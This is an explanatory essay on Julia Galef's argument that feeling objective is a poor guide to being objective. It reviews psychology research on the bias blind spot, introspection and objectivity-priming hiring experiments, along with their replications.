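# Julia Galef on why feeling objective does not make you a scout

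## What Galef says about feeling objective

Penguin Random House published *The Scout Mindset*, by the American writer and podcaster Julia Galef, in April 2021. The book distinguishes trying to find out what is true from defending what one would like to be true. In Chapter 4, Galef warns readers who assume they already seek the truth that people who feel objective often aren't, and that believing they are objective can make them question their own views less. Psychologists had been testing both claims in experiments for years before the book came out.

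Galef came to the subject through teaching. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making, and she was its president until 2016, according to the EA Forum's entry *Julia Galef*. She told Spencer Greenberg, in *Scout and Soldier Mindsets (with Julia Galef)* (2021), that she had first believed that explaining cognitive biases and logical fallacies to people would make them reason better, a view she now finds naive. But she kept seeing people on internet forums who knew the fallacies well and only ever found them in their opponents. She came to think that the main obstacle was motivation. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, remembers the same disappointment among the rationalists, the community around the blog LessWrong from which CFAR grew. He writes that learning that biases existed "didn't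 really seem to help much."

### Scouts and soldiers

Galef uses "scout mindset" for the motivation to see things as they are, not as one wishes they were, and "soldier mindset" for reasoning that defends what one already believes or wants to believe. A scout may badly want a bridge across the river, but will only draw one on the map if it is there.

The terms "scout" and "soldier" describe only how a person decides what to believe. Galef told Sean Carroll in *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality* that an entrepreneur can settle on a plan, spend three months carrying it out without second-guessing it every day, and still be a perfectly good scout. She told Greenberg that everyone is a mixture of the two, so the same person will be a scout about the address of an appointment and a soldier about politics.

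Psychologists have an older name for what soldiers do, motivated reasoning, in which what people want to be true shapes their conclusions, usually without their noticing. In Galef's description, we ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim we like and "Must I believe this?" about one we dislike. A scout asks "Is it true?" in both cases.

The two soldier questions are hard to notice because asking either one involves examining evidence. The answer to "Can I?" is nearly always yes, since almost any claim has something in its favour, and the answer to "Must I?" is nearly always no, since almost any piece of evidence has a flaw. Someone can therefore read through many documents, attentively and in good conscience, and still finish with the belief they started with.

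Galef's opening example is of investigators who felt objective but were not. In the 1890s, French investigators were looking for an officer who had passed military secrets to Germany, and they suspected Alfred Dreyfus, who was Jewish. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's 'The Scout Mindset'* (2022), by Jon Hersey, retells the story. One handwriting expert matched Dreyfus's hand to the incriminating document, and the investigators believed him. When a second expert disagreed, they found that he had connections to Jewish bankers and set his opinion aside. After Dreyfus had gone to Devil's Island, the treasonous letters started again, and the investigators inferred that another traitor had similar handwriting. Galef does not think they set out to frame anybody: "From their perspective, they were conducting an objective investigation of the evidence."

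A related idea, naive realism, explains how such people view anyone who disagrees with them. It is the assumption that one sees the world as it is, so those who disagree must be uninformed or biased. Galef's example is much smaller than a treason trial. One partner in a couple thinks "My partner is coldly ignoring me" while the other believes they are respectfully giving him space. Each partner's interpretation feels to them like fact.

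### The argument of chapter 4

A chapter-by-chapter *Book Review* on the discussion site The Motte quotes the central passage. The argument has three steps:

1. People work out whether they are objective by consulting how they feel. They feel calm and dispassionate, they notice no bias in themselves, and they conclude that they are being fair.
2. Having concluded that, they put more trust in their own intuitions and opinions "as accurate representations of reality."
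3. Trusting those opinions more, they are "less inclined" to question them.

The opening inference is a bad one for a simple reason, which is that calm has many causes. A person can be calm about a question because they have weighed it evenly. They can also be calm because the answer costs them nothing, or because they settled it years ago and no longer feel any pull from the other side. (Why people lean on the feeling anyway is bound up with the bias blind spot, the tendency to see oneself as less subject to bias than other people.)

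The later steps are a different kind of claim, that believing more strongly in their own objectivity makes people check their views less. That sounds plausible, but so does the opposite, because someone who takes pride in being objective might check their views more often to live up to the description. Reasoning alone won't settle which happens more.

### Krauss on Epstein

Galef's example is the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who defended the financier Jeffrey Epstein in an April 2011 Daily Beast article by Alexandra Wolfe, *Jeffrey Epstein's Society Friends Close Ranks*. Epstein had by then served 13 months after a 2008 conviction for soliciting prostitution from underage girls. Krauss told Wolfe that the women were not as young as the accusers had claimed. "As a scientist I always judge things on empirical evidence," he said, and he had only ever seen women aged 19 to 23 around Epstein. He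 therefore presumed that he "would believe [Epstein] over other people."

Galef calls this "a very dubious appeal to empiricism." Good science does not require people to disbelieve whatever they haven't personally witnessed. In her account, Krauss was trusting a friend over the women who accused that friend and the investigators who confirmed the accusations. She adds that when people assume they are objective thinkers, they give their conclusions "an air of unimpeachability" that is usually unwarranted.

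The rule for weighing evidence that she gave Carroll can sharpen her complaint. An observation supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Krauss was very likely to see only adult women around Epstein whether Epstein was innocent or guilty, since a man who abuses girls has every reason not to do it in front of visiting physicists. The observation that Krauss offered as his empirical evidence was therefore almost no evidence at all, and he dismissed much stronger evidence in the form of several accusers, an investigation and a conviction.

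Krauss also had reasons to want Epstein to be innocent. WBUR's *Epstein paid for a conference of top scientists in 2006* recounts that Krauss organized the conference, held in the Virgin Islands, with Epstein's money. One of Epstein's foundations reportedly gave $250,000 to the Origins Project, which Krauss directed at Arizona State University, according to Phoenix New Times' *Former ASU Professor Defended Jeffrey Epstein Before His Own Sex Scandal Arose*. The blogger Rebecca Watson objected that Krauss had not acknowledged an obvious bias, and Butterflies and Wheels' *Another one* took up her criticism.

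Krauss is an excellent example of someone whose sense of being objective was no guide to how he was reasoning. He is a much weaker example of that sense *causing* bad reasoning, because friendship and funding would have been enough on their own. Elsewhere in Wolfe's article, Jonathan Farkas, a real-estate heir who had known Epstein for 35 years, defended him by almost the same rule without appealing to science: "Unless I've seen it, I don't focus on it." Krauss's scientific self-image visibly added authority, by letting him present loyalty as method. A single anecdote can't establish whether it also made him less willing to look at the accusations.

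### Knowledge doesn't make a scout either

Galef warns that being clever and well informed, like feeling objective, does not make you a scout. Her evidence is a survey of Americans by Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, whose results she calls "the graph of despair" in talks. Kahan asked people about their politics and climate change, and scored them on what Galef calls "scientific intelligence", a mixture of science knowledge and basic analytical reasoning. Among the lowest scorers, about 33% of liberals and about 33% of conservatives accepted that humans are warming the planet. Among the highest scorers, nearly 100% of liberals and 20% of conservatives did.

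Carroll pointed out to Galef that the two sides do not move equally. Conservatives drop by 13 points while liberals climb by more than 60, so most of the gap comes from liberals moving toward the answer climate scientists give. Galef agreed, but said that any drop is shocking if you expected knowledge to bring people together.

The cause of this pattern is less clear. Galef told Carroll that she doesn't think the data support the popular explanation, which is that clever people are better at finding defences for what they want to believe. Arnold Kling gives that explanation in *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, a review of the book, where he writes that intelligence and education make a person better able to operate as a soldier. Galef guesses instead that people who score high on science also tend to care more about politics, so they know better which answer their side expects and have a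 stronger motive to give it.

Scientific American's *Why Smart People Are Vulnerable to Putting Tribe Before Truth* (2021), which reproduces Kahan's graphs, goes further and calls this use of reason "perfectly rational" for the individual when tribalism has polluted public discussion of science. Ordinary citizens' opinions about the climate have no practical effect, so they lose little by being wrong. Agreeing with their political friends, however, brings immediate benefits, as Galef also says.

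All of these explanations assume that motives are doing the work. The later dispute is over whether they need to be. People can also diverge because they started with different beliefs about whom to trust, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose two people each begin by giving human-caused warming one chance in three, which is odds of 1 to 2. Both then read a lot. One trusts mainstream climate scientists, and judges that what she has read is 40 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Her odds become 40 to 2, or about 95%. The other trusts a different set of experts, and judges that what he has read is half as likely if the claim is true. His odds become 1 to 4, which is 20%. Each has updated correctly by their own lights. Neither needed to *want* anything, and the better-read they get the further apart they go. (The numbers are invented, and they are one person's degrees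 of belief, where Kahan's are shares of a population.)

What they wanted to believe may well have influenced them earlier, when each of them decided whom to trust, but a survey that records only people's scores, politics and opinions can't confirm this. Galef told Carroll that dismissing a claim because your prior beliefs make it improbable is different from dismissing it because you don't want to accept it, and that she has no clear-cut way of telling which is happening. Alexander similarly says that he would believe a friend who reported a coyote in the California hills but doubt her if she reported a polar bear, and that this isn't bias.

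Another problem arises when Galef writes, "As people become better informed, they diverge." The graph compares people with different scores, but it does not follow anyone as they learn.

The more modest claim she made to Carroll still stands: knowledge and intelligence don't protect a person from motivated reasoning, whether or not they make it worse. Even that goes slightly beyond the survey, which shows that many people with high science scores get a well-supported scientific question wrong. But the survey result does give readers good reason to doubt that their own expertise guarantees the other side a fair hearing.

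### What to look at instead

Galef identifies scouts by their behaviour, not by whether they feel objective or how much they know: "the only real sign of a scout is whether you act like one." She lists five signs, which Mike Smith sets out in Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* (2023).

- **Telling other people when you realize they were right.** Quietly adopting their view doesn't count.
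- **How you take personal criticism.** This is about track record. Smith mentions the familiar boss who insists on honesty from subordinates and lashes out on getting it.
- **Proving yourself wrong.** The book has the case of Bethany Brookshire, a scientist who complained online that men addressed her in emails as "Ms." and women as "Dr." The post went viral, so she went back through hundreds of old emails to check. Men turned out to be more likely to call her "Dr.", and she published a correction.
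- **Taking precautions against fooling yourself.** Charles Darwin made a habit of writing down at once any fact that went against his results, because he had noticed that he forgot those faster than the favourable ones.
- **Having good critics**, meaning people you disagree with and could still name as thoughtful.

Then comes a question that she thinks may be the biggest sign of all, which Kling quotes: "Can you point to occasions in which you were in soldier mindset?" The reasoning behind it is neat. Since everyone is a soldier some of the time, a person who can't come up with any examples has probably had them and missed them. A clean record is therefore a bad sign. (The following chapter adds thought experiments for catching bias while it is happening.)

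These are better evidence than a feeling of fairness because they are events that happened on a particular day, usually in front of somebody, so the reader can ask a colleague or a spouse about them. Much of that advantage disappears if the reader answers from memory, since the person remembering is the one whose fairness is in question. It is also easy to concede small points all week and never reconsider the belief that matters.

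### Two claims, two kinds of test

Kling summarizes Galef as saying that the more convinced we are of our own objectivity, the less likely we are to be in scout mindset. That is stronger than the sentences he is summarizing, and it conflates being convinced of our objectivity with not being in scout mindset, when either could occur without the other.

The claim that feeling objective is poor evidence of being objective differs from the claim that the feeling itself makes judgment worse. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" illustrates the difference. It is useless as evidence about the tank, but it doesn't make the car run worse. It does harm only if the driver relies on it and doesn't stop for petrol.

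A researcher can test whether feeling objective is good evidence of being objective by measuring how objective people say they are and how biased their judgments are, then checking whether the first predicts the second. If it doesn't, a sensible person should give the feeling no weight in deciding whether they have been fair. But this kind of study cannot show that the feeling makes people more biased, even if those who rate themselves most objective turn out to be the most biased, because something else, such as arrogance, might cause both. To show that, the researcher would have to make some randomly chosen people more confident in their own objectivity, leave the others alone, and compare the two groups' later judgments.

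## Why looking inward does not reveal bias

Galef argues that people who look inward and notice no bias shouldn't conclude that they are being fair, because biased people usually don't notice their bias.

The evidence comes from research on the bias blind spot. *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) reported the first experiments on it, three surveys and two follow-up studies.

### Less biased than whom?

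In the first survey, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances. The descriptions used the words "effect" or "tendency" instead of "bias". On a scale from 1 (not at all) through 5 (somewhat) to 9 (strongly), the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. They acknowledged some bias in themselves but thought other people had more.

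Stanford students might have good reason to think they reason better than the average American, so 30 students in the following year's class compared themselves with their classmates instead. The gap shrank to 5.05 against 5.85. The students also rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Procrastinators generally know that they are procrastinating, but someone who overrates a colleague's work because the colleague is good-looking just thinks the work is good.

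The same pattern appeared among 76 travellers waiting for flights at San Francisco airport, who compared themselves with the other people travelling that day. This time Pronin and colleagues added more biases and had raters judge how aware people become of each one and how badly it reflects on them. The travellers rated themselves as less biased than others on the biases that are hard to notice, but not on the easy ones. The hard-to-notice biases were mostly also the embarrassing ones, and the gap between how travellers rated themselves and others correlated more strongly with how embarrassing a bias was (0.70) than with how hard it was to notice (0.42). The survey therefore can't show whether the travellers failed to see their biases or wanted to think well of themselves. Pronin and colleagues admit this, and suggest that the two reinforce each other, because people work hard to get rid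 of embarrassing faults they can see, so the ones they still have tend to be ones they can't.

The follow-up studies made the bias much harder to miss. In one, 91 Stanford students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, including objectivity, and 79 rated themselves better than average. On the next page they read that 70 to 80% of people do this. They then predicted how they would score on the most accurate and objective measures available. Of the 79, 24% expected a less flattering result, which counts as admitting the bias. Another 63% called their ratings accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

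Pronin and colleagues allow that 46 of the 91 students could have been better than average. But 60 of the 79 admitted no bias. Even if all 46 were among those 60, the other 14 were wrong, and they had just read a description of the mistake they were making.

In the last study, 20 pairs of students took a bogus test of "social intelligence". The experimenter told one member of each pair, chosen at random, that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the one who had "succeeded" thought more highly of the test. After reading about this tendency, the students in those pairs said the score had influenced their partner's opinion (4.30 on a 7-point scale) more than their own (3.57). Most of the gap came from the high scorers, who noticed that a low score had influenced their partner's opinion but overlooked the effect of their own high score.

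### Why there is nothing to find

Vanity surely explains some of this, but Pronin's main explanation is that people look for bias in the wrong place. Her review *The Introspection Illusion* (2009) describes a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that shows how. Students watched an interview with an instructor who had a foreign accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other, and students who saw the warm version found his accent more pleasant. They didn't realize that his manner had affected how they heard him, and even claimed that his accent had made them like or dislike him. Honest reflection would not have helped, because they were aware only of an accent that sounded pleasant or grating.

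Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, consider this sort of inaccessibility a more common cause of poor self-knowledge than blocking out unwelcome thoughts. A person can therefore search sincerely for a bias and still not find it.

Pronin calls the resulting mistake the introspection illusion. People trust their own inner experience as evidence about their biases, but judge everyone else by behaviour. Naive realism then leads people who have checked themselves and found no bias to conclude that whoever disagrees with them must be biased.

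Sometimes people do notice a feeling, but it is a poor sign of whether they are biased. Pronin describes an experiment in which students at a selective American university read about a plan to take 20% off the admissions scores of applicants from the Northeast. Nearly everyone opposed it, wherever they came from. The Northeasterners also felt irritated, and took the irritation as a sign that they were biased. But the experimenter had told some of them that the questionnaire's purple paper annoyed people. Those students blamed the paper, and gave themselves lower bias ratings than the other Northeasterners did.

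Pronin and Kugler, in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), examined which evidence people use to judge bias. They gave students the bogus social intelligence test, told them all they had done badly, and recorded them thinking aloud about whether the test was any good. The students then rated the test's validity and said how much their score might have biased that rating. Observers saw the score and the rating, and half of them also heard the recording.

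According to Pronin's review, the observers saw more bias in the students who had been harsher about the test (a correlation of 0.48). The students' views of their own bias barely correlated with their harshness (0.17, not reliably different from zero). Only 3 of the 27 showed any awareness on tape that they might be biased. Most observers who heard the tapes thought they were genuine, yet rated the students as just as biased as the other observers did. They believed that the students had found no bias in themselves, but didn't think this showed the students were unbiased.

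People define bias differently for themselves than for others. Pronin and Kugler asked students whether being biased at roulette, after red had come up four times in a row, would mean thinking that black must be due or placing a large bet on black. When the gambler was "you", 68% chose the thought, compared with 42% when the gambler was "Linda".

Students who read an article about how little introspection reveals stopped rating themselves as less biased than their classmates, while students who read an unrelated article continued to do so. But these ratings only measure what people say about themselves, and someone could learn to say "I'm probably as biased as everyone else" without judging any differently.

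### Biased in general, but not this time

Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross, in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* (2005), give a good reason to distrust that kind of admission. They had 99 Cornell students consider predictions about six events, such as getting an attractive job offer, developing lung cancer or living past 80. Some students rated the wishful thinking in predictions they had just made. Others rated it in predictions they might make if asked, or did the same for another student. Students saw the least wishful thinking in the predictions they had just made. A second study, in which 127 students considered ratings of their own intelligence, ethics and likability, had the same result.

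This makes sense if people rely on introspection. When they think about their judgment in general, they have no particular memory to inspect, so they fall back on their knowledge that people are biased. But when they think about a specific judgment, they remember trying to be accurate. In the first study, people also had an outside clue, which was how far a set of predictions strayed from what students would expect a typical student to say. They used this clue when judging someone else (a correlation of 0.45) but not when judging themselves (-0.01).

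People with a personal stake in a question may not see it as a source of bias, though it ought to be the easiest one to spot. In late 2000, after an Israeli-Palestinian truce collapsed, Ehrlinger and colleagues approached 68 people at campus events about the conflict. They asked Jewish, Arab and Muslim students whether a person's background gave them an illuminating perspective or a biased one. Each side saw more bias in the other side's background than that side saw in its own. Arab and Muslim students rated their own background as more illuminating than biasing, while Jewish students rated theirs near the middle.

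The pattern held even for an issue as minor as access to a weight room. Varsity athletes thought that being a varsity athlete would help a student committee member see the issue clearly, and that being an intramural athlete would make it harder. Intramural athletes thought the opposite.

People do learn from experience, as Ehrlinger and colleagues acknowledge, and someone with a stake in a question may know more about it than a bystander. But it is suspicious that each side allows this for its own members and not for its opponents.

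### How many people must be wrong?

In *Bias Blind Spot*, Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) turned the surveys into a 14-item questionnaire and gave it to 661 online workers in the United States. 85.2% rated themselves as less biased than the average American by a statistically significant margin, and only one person rated themselves as more biased by such a margin.

If "average" means the median, at most 50 people in 100 can be less biased than average. When 85 in 100 say they are, at least 35 of them are wrong.

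That calculation assumes that by "average" people mean the median. In a group where nine people have a bias score of 1 and the tenth has a score of 11, the mean is 2, and nine out of ten really are below it. The calculation also assumes that the online workers are about as biased as Americans in general, which nobody checked. The comparisons with classmates and fellow travellers are safer on this second point, because participants were comparing themselves with a group they belonged to.

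Even if both assumptions hold, the sum does not show which people are wrong. Up to 50 of the 85 may be correct, and they gave the same answer as the others. By the rule for weighing evidence that Galef gave Carroll, if fair and unfair people say "I'm less biased than most" equally often, hearing someone say it should not change our opinion of how fair they are.

The data suggest that the truth is not far from that. Scopelliti and colleagues gave 100 of their participants six standard tests of decision-making, covering things like overconfidence and letting money already spent sway a choice. The size of a person's blind spot had no significant correlation with any of them. (With 100 people, they could have missed a modest one.)

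### Does the finding hold up?

Pronin's original samples were small, but the main result has held up in a much larger test. In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021) repeated the work with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, after registering their plans in advance. People again rated themselves as less biased than others, by one standard deviation (Cohen's d = 1.00). When the researchers described the better-than-average effect to participants, only 21% of a student sample and 18% of a larger American one admitted to it.

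People also claimed to have less trouble than others with procrastination, public speaking and planning, though this gap was only about a third as large (0.34). Pronin and colleagues found no such gap in the original study, probably because only 30 students took the relevant survey. Introspection still helps explain why the gap is wider for biases than for failings people can see in themselves, but it doesn't explain why there is a gap for visible failings at all. The most likely reason for that gap seems to be that people flatter themselves.

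Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, found the effect again in two experiments with 1,057 people, but raised a more awkward objection. Before rating anyone, participants read that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people. Participants who then rate the average person as biased may be repeating what they have just read. The description doesn't tell them whether they have the tendency themselves. In line with this, 74% of participants in the first experiment rated others above the midpoint of the scale, while only about half rated themselves above it.

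The wording probably inflates the gap in the surveys. It explains the result of Pronin and Kugler's experiment less well, because observers and test-takers knew about the same harsh rating and only the observers treated it as a sign of bias.

Mandel and colleagues also asked people whether they had judged bias by getting inside a person's head or by considering how people generally behave. Reliance on introspection explained only about 1% of the differences in people's blind spots. This is weak evidence against Pronin's account, because the question asks people to introspect about how they reached a judgment, which they do poorly if Pronin is right.

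### Cleverness and advice

Intelligence does not seem to be much protection. According to Mandel and colleagues, a 2012 study by West, Meserve and Stanovich found slightly larger blind spots in people who scored higher on several measures of cognitive ability and thinking style. That study used self-reported scores on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. Mandel and colleagues gave their participants a reasoning test instead and got the same result, with a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments.

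Mandel and colleagues tested whether clever people have larger blind spots because they really are less biased and know it. They used six tasks that measure bias directly. Cleverer participants showed less bias on three of them, but this did not account for their larger blind spots.

Scopelliti and colleagues, however, found *smaller* blind spots among people with more education and among people who did better on puzzles where the obvious answer is wrong. All of these relationships are weak, and none would justify a clever person in skipping the question of whether they are biased or assuming they are worse than everyone else.

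The size of people's blind spots does seem to affect how much they use help from others. Scopelliti and colleagues had 178 people guess the weights of 30 household objects from photographs. After each guess, participants saw what they took to be another participant's guess and could revise their own. People with larger blind spots moved a smaller share of the way toward the other guess. They also benefited less from training designed to reduce a different bias.

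This is the closest these studies come to showing that overestimating one's own fairness is harmful, but stubbornness could easily cause both a large blind spot and a dislike of advice.

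## Whether thinking oneself objective makes judgment worse

In *"I Think It, Therefore It's True"* (2007), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested whether thinking oneself objective makes judgment worse. They had some people think about their own objectivity just before making a hiring decision.

They expected that people who had just thought "I am objective" would assume their next thoughts came from an objective source. These people would then feel free to act on those thoughts, even on a stereotype they would normally hold back. This is very close to Galef's argument that people who believe they are objective trust their own intuitions more.

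### The factory manager

In the first experiment, 65 men rated an applicant for a factory manager job. Morinaga, Urushidani and colleagues (2016) reused the scenario in Japan in *自己客観性は採用決定に影響を及ぼすのか*. The reader plays an executive at a cement company assessing an applicant who knows the technical side well but has trouble getting on with people. Some of the men read about a male applicant and the others about a female one.

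Half of the participants first answered four questions about their own objectivity. In questions of this kind, people rate how much they agree with statements such as "My decision making is rational and objective." Psychologists call this an objectivity prime because it reminds people that they believe they are objective just before they make a judgment.

The primed men preferred the male applicant, rating him 5.06 on an 11-point scale and the woman 3.75, a gap of 0.76 standard deviations. The other men rated him 3.24 and the woman 4.05, a difference that could be chance in groups of this size. Primed men rated the male applicant 1.82 points higher than the other men did, and the woman only 0.30 lower. The questions had no such effect on the 77 women who also rated the applicants.

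Uhlmann and Cohen ran two smaller experiments to find out where the preference came from. In one, 35 men also reported how strongly they held traditional beliefs about men's and women's work, and the questions about objectivity led those with strong traditional beliefs to favour the man. In the other, the researchers subtly reminded some of 38 students of gender stereotypes. Those students discriminated more when they had also been thinking about their own objectivity.

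### What the questions changed

The primed men judged worse, though they didn't feel noticeably more objective than the men who hadn't been primed. They rated their objectivity at 8.05 on average, against 7.77 for the others, which is not a reliable difference. Nearly everyone in these experiments already thought they were objective, and the questions only made them think about it at that moment.

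This makes the experiment a less direct test of Galef's claim than it appears. Galef worries about people who stop questioning themselves because they are convinced of their objectivity. Uhlmann and Cohen compared people who were equally convinced of their objectivity, some of whom had just been reminded of it. They also measured how people rated applicants, not how much they questioned their own opinions.

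In a supplementary study of 70 men, those who *rejected* gender stereotypes favoured the male applicant less after the objectivity questions. If thinking about one's objectivity simply made people more sexist or more careless, these men should have favoured him more or shown no change. The questions seem instead to have made each man act more on what he already believed.

Acting on one's beliefs is only a problem if the beliefs are wrong. An experienced doctor who trusts her judgment that a patient's rash is harmless will usually be right, and second-guessing herself would not make her a better doctor. So even if the experiments are taken at face value, it is more accurate to say that feeling objective makes people rely more on the opinions they already hold than to say that it makes them biased. That should still worry someone who can't tell which of those opinions are biased.

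### Sixteen men to a group

The experiments were very small, so their results may not deserve to be taken at face value. Dividing 65 men into four groups leaves about 16 in each. Groups of that size give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two of them only if the true difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for psychology. The observed preference among primed men was smaller than that. A rough calculation gives a range for the true preference from almost nothing to about 1.5 standard deviations.

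To show that the questions changed anything, Uhlmann and Cohen needed the gap between the applicants to be different for primed and unprimed men. The difference between two gaps is noisier than either gap, and it would have to be about 1.4 standard deviations for the experiment to detect it reliably. The difference they observed was about 1.2 standard deviations.

A small experiment can be right, but when only very large differences can reach statistical significance, those that do tend to be overestimates, partly because of luck. The effects in many other priming experiments of that period disappeared when researchers repeated them with more people. The third experiment most resembles those, because its students picked up stereotypes from subtle cues, whereas people at least notice when they are answering direct questions about themselves.

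### Swapping gender for age

Lindner, Graser and Nosek ran a much larger version with 1,590 volunteers from the research website Project Implicit (*Age-Based Hiring Discrimination as a Function of Equity Norms and Self-Perceived Objectivity*, 2014). The job was marketing manager at a trendy company, and the applicant was a man aged either 31 or 54. One group began with questions about their objectivity. Another began with questions suggesting they might sometimes be biased, with wording such as "occasionally just go with what I want". The control group made the hiring decision first and answered one of the questionnaires afterwards.

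The control group rated the two applicants about equally, giving the younger man 4.00 on a 6-point scale and the older man 4.07. People who first answered the objectivity questions preferred the younger man, 4.23 to 3.95 (d = 0.28). This is the best support for Uhlmann and Cohen's result. Since 65% of participants were women, it also suggests that the effect isn't confined to men.

The evidence is slightly weaker than reported. Lindner and colleagues give a p value of .001 for the overall effect of the questions on age preference, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong about once in a thousand tries. But their statistic, F(2, 1582) = 4.67, corresponds to a p value of just over .009, or about once in a hundred tries, which is still reasonably strong evidence.

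The bigger difficulty is that people who answered the questions about *bias* also preferred the younger man, by 4.18 to 3.97 (d = 0.21). Lindner and colleagues had hoped these questions would make people fairer, and suggest that they backfired because people rejected the idea that they could be biased. The statements were very mild, yet only 47% of people agreed even slightly that their decisions could be subject to bias, while 96% of those asked about objectivity agreed that they were objective. Denying that you are biased may be another way of telling yourself you are objective.

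That could be right, but it is an explanation made to fit a surprising result. It also implies that the preference for the younger man should be strongest among those who rejected the bias statements and weak or absent among the 47% who accepted them. Lindner and colleagues have put their data online, so anyone can check whether this pattern holds.

The experiment can't separate the effect of thinking about objectivity from the effect of filling in a questionnaire, because the control group answered nothing before rating the applicant. Answering any questions about how you make decisions might change how you then make one, for instance by making you more deliberate about matching the applicant to a "hip" company. This more mundane explanation would cover both groups. To rule it out, the experiment would need a third group that answered questions about something unrelated, such as their eating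 habits, before rating the applicant.

People's accounts of their own decisions did not reveal any of this. Those who answered the bias questions first said the applicant's age had mattered less to them than the control group did, although they were the ones favouring the younger man. The objectivity group also tended to say age had mattered less, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Reminding people that the law forbids age discrimination raised both applicants' ratings and made people say they had given more weight to expertise, but it did not change the size of the preference for the younger man.

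### Attempts to repeat the original

Morinaga and colleagues repeated the second of the 2007 experiments with male students in Japan, using materials that Uhlmann sent them. They analysed 105 men, 23 to 27 per group, and found no significant effects. The primed men rated the male applicant 3.93 on a 7-point scale and the female applicant 3.79, while the unprimed men rated them 3.62 and 3.83. The 63 men with the most traditional attitudes to men's and women's work didn't show the effect either.

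This is weak evidence against the original result. The small differences run in the predicted direction, and groups of about 25 could easily miss an effect the size of the one Lindner and colleagues found. Most of the students were in their first year of university, and Morinaga and colleagues wonder whether playing a company executive gave them any real sense of power. The unprimed men also answered the objectivity questions just before the ones about gender roles, which may have affected their answers. The researchers therefore dropped their plan to test whether traditional men reacted more strongly to the prime, and ran simpler analyses instead.

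*我思う，故に正しい。* ("I think, therefore I am right"), a 2016 conference abstract by the same team (Urushidani, Komatsu and colleagues), adds two small samples that included women. Among 25 women who had been in the room when the questionnaires were handed out, those who answered the objectivity questions before rating the male applicant rated him higher. In another experiment with 55 students, the questions again changed only the women's ratings, but the change didn't clearly depend on the applicant's sex. In the American experiment, the questions had affected only the men's ratings. The reversal may be cultural, but with so few people, chance is a much better guess.

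*Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), which Uhlmann co-wrote, is the most important replication. It combined materials from the 2005 and 2007 hiring experiments in a larger study, with predictions registered in advance. Men judging applicants for police chief now favoured the women overall, by a small margin (d = 0.13), and favoured them more when the researchers made them feel objective. Women showed something like the old pattern of discrimination against female applicants, but whether it appeared depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

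Almost nobody had seen this coming. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 expected men to discriminate against the female applicants.

One possible explanation is that the effect is real and attitudes have changed. If thinking about your objectivity makes you act on what you already believe, and men now believe that women have been held back in jobs like this one, the prime should push them toward the woman. The results for the 70 men in the 2007 supplementary study also fit this explanation.

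This explanation is appealing, but it hasn't yet had a hard test. Tierney and colleagues were comparing four theories that disagreed, so they wrote down beforehand that the prime might increase favouritism toward women, increase discrimination against them, or do nothing. One of these predictions was bound to come true. They think the theory that did best overall is that experienced participants guess what the study is about and avoid looking sexist, which is one of the theories that predicted the prime would have no effect.

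The claim that thinking yourself objective makes your judgment worse is a reasonable hypothesis with mixed support. Uhlmann and Cohen found a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, but the shift was roughly 0.35 in Lindner and colleagues' experiment and under 0.3 in Japan, and for men it went the other way in the 2020 study. A convincing test would use a large sample, measure people's beliefs well before the experiment, predict from those beliefs which way each person will move, and include a group that answers unrelated questions.

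There is even less evidence for the more hopeful idea that people who think of themselves as objective will take extra care to be objective. In the experiment on age, the objectivity questions moved people away from treating the applicants equally. The men in the 2020 study also moved away from equal treatment, but in the opposite direction from earlier participants.

### The people who feel most objective

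Another approach is to measure how objective people think they are, without trying to change it, and check whether those who feel more objective are more biased. Uhlmann and Cohen did this in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). People judged a man or a woman for the job of police chief, which is stereotypically male. They considered the woman no less tough or educated than an identical man, but they tended to decide that the job called for whatever qualifications the man happened to have. The people who considered themselves most objective did this the most.

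That is a good reason not to trust a feeling of objectivity, but it doesn't show what caused what. Feeling objective may have made people careless about their standards. Or shifting their standards may have made them feel objective, since someone who has just chosen the man "because the job needs a streetwise officer" can cite a respectable reason. Arrogance may also have caused both.

Even the correlation has not been stable. When Tierney and colleagues repeated this part of the work, the people who saw themselves as most objective adjusted the criteria in favour of the female applicants. They were still changing the standards to suit one sex, so the result doesn't show that feeling objective makes people fair. But it means that thinking oneself objective isn't linked to any particular prejudice.

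In *The Objectivity Illusion and Voter Polarization in the 2016 Presidential Election*, Schwalbe, Cohen and Ross (2020) got closer to showing cause and effect by following American voters through the 2016 presidential debates. Supporters of both candidates thought that their own side was responding to proper considerations and that the other side was biased. Those who thought so most strongly later judged the debates more one-sidedly, and their political attitudes became more extreme. Both patterns held even when the researchers compared people who had started out equally partisan.

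The voters gave their opinions of each side before they judged the debates, so their verdicts can't have caused those opinions. This solves one of the problems in the 2005 study, but something else could still have caused both. For example, two voters might both tick "strong supporter" when only one of them watches partisan television every night. From watching it, that voter could come to believe both that the other side is biased and that its candidate lost the debate. Adjusting for how partisan people say they are removes only the part of partisanship that the question measures.

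The voters were also judging their side, not themselves. Someone could be modest about their own reasoning and still think the other party's supporters are fools. The study is therefore better evidence about naive realism than about people's belief in their own objectivity.

### Setting the standard first

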